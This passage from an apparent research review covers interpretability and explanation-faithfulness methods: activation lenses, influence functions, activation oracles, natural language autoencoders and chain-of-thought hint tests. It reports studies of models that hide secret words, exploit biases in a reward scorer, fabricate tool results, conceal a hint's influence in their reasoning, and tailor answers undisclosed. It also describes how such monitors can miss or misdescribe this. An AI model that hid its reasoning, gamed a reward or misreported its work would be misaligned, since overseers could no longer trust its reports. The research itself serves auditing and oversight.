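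Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects many false positives, though, and thinks the lens will be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Still, his team needed only 25 prompts to build a lens, whereas an attribution graph requires a trained transcoder.

For a user, the lens may be most valuable when it reveals an assessment the model doesn't state. In some of Anthropic's examples, it showed Sonnet 4.5 noticing a bug in code and recognising suspicious search results as a prompt injection. But a list without warning words should not reassure anyone, because the model may have missed the problem or handled it outside the J-space. The lens can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't noticed, unless the reader recognises a wrong intermediate step.

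### Influence functions

If a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a user may want to know where the error came from. Training-data attribution methods look for the training examples that most affected an output.

An influence function estimates how the output would have changed if training had given one example slightly more weight. Let f be the output we care about, such as the logit for "Sydney", let z be a training example, and let L(z) be the model's error on it. Then

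$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on z pushes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned). H describes how sharply the total training error rises as the parameters move, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would greatly increase error on the other examples. The first term converts the resulting movement into a change in the output.

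For example, suppose a one-parameter model learns the average of 2, 4, 4 and 10, which is 5, by minimising half the squared error. H is 1, and the influence of the 10 is 10 − 5 = 5. Each example has a quarter of the total weight, so the estimated effect of removing the 10 is −5 / 4 = −1.25, giving a new average of 3.75. The true average of 2, 4 and 4 is 3.33, so the estimated change has the right sign but is a quarter too small.

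With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the estimate for removing one would be within 0.1% of the true change. But if we removed half of the numbers at once, the estimate would be only half the true change, however many numbers there were. This is a problem for language models because thousands of documents may state the same fact. Removing any one would change almost nothing, so each could have a tiny influence even though the model learned the fact from them together. Backup heads cause the same problem for ablation.

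Language models also violate the formula's assumptions that training has reached a minimum of the error and that a slightly different dataset would lead to a nearby minimum. Developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches a minimum, and a second run could produce quite different parameters. The result is safer to read as the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model than as a prediction about retraining it from scratch.

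The calculation is also too large to do exactly. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries. Among the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, some replace H with a simpler matrix called the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which researchers can break into manageable blocks. TRAK compresses the gradients (the ∇ terms) into much shorter lists. TracIn avoids H altogether by using copies of the model saved during training:

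$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z'; \theta_t)$$

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output we want to explain, θ is the parameters in each saved copy, and η is the training step size at that point. The score is high if learning from z repeatedly pushed the parameters in a direction that also made z′ more likely.

The most direct way to test a method's accuracy is to remove the examples it ranks highly, retrain the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers can also train many models on random subsets of the data and compare the predicted outputs with the real ones. Both tests are practical for small models but not for the largest ones, because even one retraining run would cost far too much. Testing is also difficult because two runs on identical data can give different answers by chance, and that variation may be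 larger than the effect of any one document.

### Searching for exact matches

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It looks for maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data and can't be extended without losing the match. It keeps the longer and more distinctive spans and shows the user the documents that contain them.

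The search involves no approximation, so any match it reports is in the training data. But a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents that had little to do with the answer, and the model may have learned a fact from a text that words it differently. An influence function could in principle find that text, but the user would have to trust a long chain of approximations.

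For the Sydney answer, an exact match in the training data might lead to a travel blog that makes the same mistake, or to a quiz that lists Sydney as one of the wrong options. Reading either source would help a user decide how much to rely on the answer. An ordinary web search could give similar help, and might also find a reliable page that names Canberra. A training data match adds evidence about where the model may have picked up the claim, but the claim can be false in both the source and the answer. For most commercial models, users can't search the training data because the developers don't publish it.

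## Can another model put the activations into words?

The J-lens produces a list of words, and a probe produces a score for a property that researchers chose in advance. Neither gives a sentence about what the model was doing. To get one, researchers have trained language models to take activations as input and describe them in English. These models are called activation verbalisers.

A verbaliser's output is much easier to read than an attribution graph. But the verbaliser is a language model and can make things up, and a reader can't check its sentences against the activations, which are only long lists of numbers.

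### Asking questions about activations

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. The first systems handled narrow topics, such as the contents of a model's system prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) presented verbalisers meant to answer any question.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. Suppose the original model has read a film review. A researcher saves its activations from one layer, then gives the oracle a prompt that contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never sees the review. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each saved activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at the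 matching placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The formula scales v to the length of h, so the same oracle can handle activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, such as one telling the assistant to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, adapted from seven existing datasets. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

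### Four audits

They then tested the oracles on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to have a hidden or harmful trait. The oracles had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

| Task | What the oracle had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% correct, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
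| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that the model follows but doesn't reveal | 59%, against 52% |
| User gender | The gender that the model assumes its user has and denies knowing | Better than the best earlier interpretability method |
| Emergent misalignment | What kind of bad advice the model learned to give | 2 out of 5, the same as the best earlier interpretability method |

On the last task, the oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. A score of 2 means an auditing program using the oracle identified the subject of the bad advice, such as risky investments.

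The oracles did this with one question each, while the earlier methods needed tuning for every task. But the oracles did not always beat methods that ignore the activations. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method was to have the model itself continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

Verbalisers might only be recovering the text the model was reading. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked an oracle reading the models' activations for details that were not in the sentence, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore getting information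 from the activations that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. Nobody had trained them to express uncertainty, so a reader cannot tell a guess from a real finding.

### An oracle can learn to leave something out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles got worse at auditing a particular model after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to hide one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies.

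The results were clearest for models that gave helpful hints about their secret word and were trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word. These differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret. The scores aren't comparable with the 21% in the table, which came from a different model and different prompts.

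A probe could read the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information still reached the oracle, but the oracle had learned not to report it. One plausible reason is that the word was present throughout training but the questions were rarely about it, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If an auditor asks such an oracle about a hidden concept and gets an innocent answer, that answer is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

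### From activation to text and back

Someone also has to ask an oracle the right question, and the wording can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up, unrelated story about memorable brand names.

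Their main method, published by Anthropic in May 2026, needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If AV stands for the verbaliser and AR for the reconstructor, training reduces the average squared error:

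$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average}\left[\, \lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation:

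$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average}\left[\, \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2 \,\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up stage. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text, ask it what a language model reading that text must be "thinking about", and train the verbaliser to produce such summaries from the activations. A penalty later in training keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this style. The finished descriptions read like an account of a model's thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

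### Why false text can score well

Nothing in the squared error requires a description to be true. Imagine an activation from a text about a Korean dynasty, for which the verbaliser writes three descriptions:

| Description | True of the text? | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Korean dynastic history | Yes | 0.30 |
| Korean dynastic history, mentions King Jungjong | No, the text never names him | 0.28 |
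| Korean cooking | No | 0.55 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. The king's name is a false claim about the text, but training rewards it if it helps the reconstructor find the right part of history, as it may. If the name had no effect on the reconstruction error, training would not penalize it.

A description can also be accurate but uninformative. The model computed the activation from the words before it, and the reconstructor is a partial copy of that model, so the verbaliser could score well by repeating those words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, to measure how well copying could do. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a version of the NLA that tended to quote the text. A high FVE is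 therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything a reader could not get from the transcript.

A third possibility is that the two models develop a private code, using "rabbit", for example, to mean something unrelated to rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

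In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes in small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording, which a second, separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored. These artificial texts make codes easier to detect and perhaps easier to develop, so the result shows that the training objective permits codes but doesn't establish that large NLAs use them.

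### Right theme, wrong details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions against the text that Claude Opus 4.6 was reading. Claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the theme. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

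Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B suggests a reason. Much of the detail seems to be missing from the activation, so a verbaliser that has learned to write in specifics has to invent it. Changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive: it detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims equally often, the true figure would still be below 10%. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic.

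*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests separately whether a description identifies an activation and whether it distinguishes a true account of that activation from a false one, using an NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. Given descriptions of activations from different conversations, the reconstructor picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it picked the original 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is barely distinguishable from guessing.

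The study is small, covers one NLA and treats the verbaliser's original description as true, although it may already have contained errors. A person could also catch many of the changed claims by reading the transcript. But people can't check claims about what the model planned or believed this way, and the reconstructor was little help even with the claims that are easier to check, although it had the real activation to compare against.

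The general content of a description can, however, follow the activation closely even when its details are unreliable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations in four open models. For example, taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" should produce a description that mentions a queen. Over about 30,000 such combinations, 80–87% of descriptions named the expected word and very few named the subtracted one, although the NLAs had never trained on combined activations. The NLAs also named most of the secret words in Taboo models from the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations.

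### Testing what an auditor wants to know

Developers use verbalisers when auditing models before release. Auditors mostly want information they can't get from the model's output, and a test with questions only about the input text can't show whether NLAs provide it. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published three tests on Qwen3-8B that come closer to showing this.

The first experiment concerns latent knowledge, which is information that a model has but doesn't report. The researchers collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and removed any that gave away the author's age group, the historical period or the writer's native language. They then asked Qwen for these facts, using either the document itself or NLA descriptions of Qwen's activations while it read the document. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all 32 phrasings of the question, so the descriptions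 contained useful information that Qwen could not state from the text alone.

The second tests whether a hint caused a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing kept two kinds of wrong answer. In one, Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly when the square was removed. In the other, it gave the same wrong answer either way. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read an NLA description of the activation at the last square and judged which kind of wrong answer Qwen had given. This tests explanation better than asking what the square meant, because it is about why Qwen answered as it did.

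In the third test, Qwen had to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a broken tool. The researchers kept the tasks on which it reliably made something up without admitting it, then checked whether the descriptions indicated the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm, so a warning would be a good reason to check the answer. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

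### More layers, fewer errors and the cost of longer training

An ordinary NLA reads one layer at one position, and the choice of layer affects what it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model linked the model's behaviour to the scoring system. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's specific biases but not the scoring system.

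Bazzani and Mossing fed the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, plus a weighted mixture of activations from earlier positions. With several layers, the verbaliser improved at finding some of the secret words and at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into an early layer. The improvement on injected concepts is unsurprising, since the verbaliser could now read layers close to the injection. On the other tests it did about as well as before or better. Adding the earlier positions mainly helped it identify the historical period of a book.

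They also added a reward for factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations, then scored it from 1 to 9. A short final phase of this training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, though the verbaliser became less sensitive to injected concepts. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions had fewer false claims, largely because the descriptions became vague. For a Korean language programme's announcement of a Cornell gift card giveaway, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned a "likely university setting".

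The accuracy reward also did not cover uncheckable claims, including any about the model's inner state. It may therefore have improved the descriptions only where a reader could check them against the transcript. Readers who find those parts accurate might then trust the uncheckable parts more than they should.

Every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. The scores then diverged, and further training did not improve all of them.

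| Test | After the first 100 steps | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret words, injected concepts | Kept improving for most of training | The verbaliser was still learning to report them |
| Historical period, method used on a maths problem | Declined | Mentioning them does little for reconstruction |
| Influence of a hint, age of a blog's author | Stayed flat | The activations may contain little about them |

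Reconstruction kept improving throughout, so a developer who watched only the FVE would have seen progress while some descriptions became less useful. The reasons in the table are Bazzani and Mossing's untested suggestions. The maths score has a weakness too, because it counts a description as a success if the method it mentions is plausible, even if the model didn't use that method.

### Does the text tell more than the transcript?

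For many questions, reading the transcript works at least as well as reading descriptions of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their main tests, so they used those tests only to compare NLAs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect invented facts, but simple prompting also did this well. In the latent-knowledge test, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. An auditor with access to a stronger model may do better by showing it the text.

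The hint test results are even less encouraging, because neither the redesigned NLA nor longer training improved the score. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study in which adding the output of NLAs or several similar tools to the transcript did not improve predictions of whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Verbalisers are more useful when the relevant information isn't in the transcript, such as a secret that a model learned during fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor the altered Haiku model and asked it to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without seeing any training data, while a sparse autoencoder gave no reliable benefit. But when the auditor could search the pretraining data, it found documents describing the supposed biases, and the NLA didn't help.

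An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, and can miss things. In one safety test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Claude Opus 4.6's own responses did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Even at tokens right next to where Claude had written that it might be in a test, the descriptions didn't mention it.

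### Descriptions and explanations

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the technical paper cautions that the training objective doesn't require a description to have any meaningful relation to the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model.

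Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA description mentioned rabbits. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they asked the model for an odd number while offering a reward for even ones in the system prompt. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

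They interpret the second result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may have worked like a new instruction, which would change the answer whether the original state was a belief, a record of the prompt or a tendency towards even numbers. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect the model in line with those words, but it is weaker evidence that the verbaliser's original sentence was correct.

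The same doubt applies to claims that a model knows it is being tested. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Some state in the model evidently differs between these cases, but it could represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

The most convincing cases are those in which researchers found evidence that didn't depend on the NLA. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.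 The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Both cases are successes selected by the method's developers.

It therefore makes sense to treat a verbaliser's sentences as leads to investigate, and to give more weight to repeated themes than to single details. Even a true sentence is usually only part of an explanation. "The model is thinking of Texas" corresponds to one node in the attribution graph for the Dallas question, without the edges that connect it to the answer. Finding out whether that state affected the answer still requires intervening on the model, which a user who has only the sentence can't do.

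## Does the model's own written reasoning explain its answer?

The explanation users see is usually text that the model wrote itself, and few see an attribution graph or a description of the model's activations. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and this text reads like an account of how they reached the answer. Researchers have several ways to test whether the model did reach its answer that way, and the results sometimes conflict.

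### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. The model computes each new token from the earlier ones, so the trace can affect the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after answering.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning traces, while DeepSeek R1, an open model, makes the raw text available. A summary can mislead users even when the trace is accurate. Suppose a trace includes "the user's professor thinks it's B, so B is probably right", and the summary becomes "compared the options and found that B fits best". A user who sees only the summary won't learn that the model relied on the professor's opinion.

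Most of the tests below use raw traces, so their results may not hold for summaries. These tests also don't measure how readers respond, but Palod and colleagues found that traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong ones.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers add something to the prompt to influence the model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

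Young's version has two runs. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced it. The faithfulness rate is then

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

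A 2025 study by Chen and co-authors (not the group that searched for competing circuits) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged them in less than 2% of cases.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found much higher rates. He scored the traces in two ways. In one, a language model judged whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any trace that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the rest to a panel of language models.

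| Model | Judged on dependence | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

DeepSeek R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Qwen3.5-27B's two scores differ by 30 points, probably because a trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

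How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rate was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The lower rates are probably closer to ordinary use, because people often mention an opinion when they ask a question but rarely supply a stolen answer key.

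Users who read only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to check 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in another 11.8% neither did. So about two-thirds of the final answers didn't mention the hint, although a keyword search is a crude test.

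### Preferences that arrive through a tool

Models increasingly work as agents that read emails and documents, so something outside the user's question may influence their answers. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, the largest of which was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

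In one scenario, the model gets a question about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's politics. It appears in the user's message or in a tool's output. The researchers then check whether the answer follows the user's preference and whether the trace states an intention to tailor it, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference.

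Every model disclosed the tailoring less often when the evidence came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model also disclosed it less often when it had to infer the preference. But a low disclosure rate does little harm if the model rarely follows the preference, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often tailoring went undisclosed:

$$\text{undisclosed} = f\,(1 - d)$$

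Here f is the share of answers that follow the preference, and d is the share of those answers whose trace discloses the tailoring. If f is 50% and d is 40%, the undisclosed share is 30%. The undisclosed share was 3 to 21 points higher when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, again in every model. The model with the 77-point gap, OLMo 3.1-32B, rarely followed preferences that came through a tool, so its undisclosed share stayed low. Each scenario has only two sides, so some answers would probably have matched the preference anyway, and these figures may overstate the undisclosed influence.

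Asking the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models, but on four of those the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed tailoring rose for user messages. It widened the gap on four others.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers from the largest model in each family. Given the conversation, answer and trace, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. It did almost as well without the trace, which added only 0.01 to 0.02 to its score when the preference was in the user's message and no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool.

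### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Researchers can also change the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes early experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

Suppose a model's reasoning trace contains "17 × 3 = 51" and researchers change the 51 to 61. If the final answer rises by 10, the model was using that number. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence from Boppana and colleagues (2026) that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that probes applied before a model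 had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints as accurately as a language model that read the whole trace.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. The model may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction in its trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that the model may be unlikely to write the edited trace itself, so its response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. The paper also points out that a model may reach an answer by several routes at once while its trace describes only one.

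A changed answer doesn't show that the trace is complete either. A professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and that argument might then lead the model to choose C. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the trace would pass the test without mentioning the professor.

Researchers can use activation patching to look for the influence inside the model. For example, they could run the model with and without the professor's opinion, then swap activations at the positions of the trace to see how much of the opinion's effect passes through the written text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, cite Yeo and colleagues (2025) among those who use activations to test whether information relevant to the answer passes through the trace. Such a test can show that some of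 the influence bypassed the text, but it doesn't put the missing reason into words.

### Comparing the trace with the circuit beneath it

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's written reasoning with attribution graphs of the computation behind it. The method, CIE-Scorer, picks a few tokens in each sentence because tracing every token would take too much memory. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It then traces a small circuit for these tokens, and a second network compresses the circuit into a vector.

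The method also makes a vector for the written sentence, by averaging the activations of its tokens at a middle layer. It links the sentences into two graphs, one from the circuits and one from the text, and measures the distance, s, between them. A large distance means that the trace is probably unfaithful. CIE-Scorer learns to measure this distance from traces that people have labelled:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average}\left[(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\; m - s)\right]$$

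Here y is 1 for a trace labelled unfaithful and 0 for one labelled faithful. Training reduces the distance between the two graphs for faithful traces and increases it for unfaithful ones until it reaches m.

On traces from Llama-3.1-8B, CIE-Scorer agreed with the labels 69–78% of the time across four sets of questions. A language model that judged only the text agreed 53–74% of the time, but CIE-Scorer had the advantage of training on such labels. An earlier circuit-based classifier is a fairer comparison. It scored 68% on a set of factual questions, compared with 78% for CIE-Scorer, and ran out of memory on two of the other sets.

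The main weakness is the labels, which annotators assigned from visible signs. For example, they marked a trace as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen. A detector can therefore match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the model's computation. A test that doesn't use human judgement deleted steps from the trace and checked whether the answer changed. Its results agreed with the labels only 37–72% of the time.

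The vector for the written text comes from the model's activations, so CIE-Scorer compares two internal representations rather than checking what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues also found that very different circuits can support the same behaviour, so the traced circuit is not a definitive account of the computation.

Wang, He and colleagues use the J-lens instead of circuits, turning activations into words at each layer and stage of the reasoning trace. They compared pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, to find words that distinguished the two groups. In the faithful traces, the activations stayed close to words about the task and moved towards words about checking near the end. In the unfaithful traces, words about explaining and reporting dominated.

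A classifier trained on these patterns averaged about 0.74 balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.65 for the best alternative. Four of its five test sets come from the same human-labelled benchmark that Shen and colleagues used. The words also describe how unfaithful traces tend to look, so a user couldn't learn from them that a particular answer came from a professor's opinion.

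### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader gets a question and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original question, answer and explanation, then predicts the answer to a changed question. An explanation that simply gives away the original answer is less likely to pass the second test.

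Suppose a model answers that a patient has no heart disease and cites his age, 45, as the main reason. A reader might expect a different answer if the patient were 70. If the model's answer stays the same, the explanation was misleading.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations improve such predictions. Readers can already guess many answers without an explanation, so the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

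$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%, because it removes a quarter of the errors.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most tasks, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11–37%. The conclusion was the same when readers saw reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

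A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

For the larger and more recent models, about 6–9% of explanations misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

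All five readers were language models, and people might gain more or less from the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version of the test in which both people and models make predictions before and after seeing the explanation.

The patients and dilemmas in Mayne and colleagues' study also had only a few listed details, so an explanation could easily name the right one. In ordinary use, the cause can be something nobody would think to list. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained code with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's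 inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

NLAs and similar tools didn't help another model predict the effects of such edits, perhaps because their output rarely linked cause and effect. The output usually covered both the cause and the behaviour, but for the edits that mattered, the NLA's output included a causal link between them in only 0.6% of cases.

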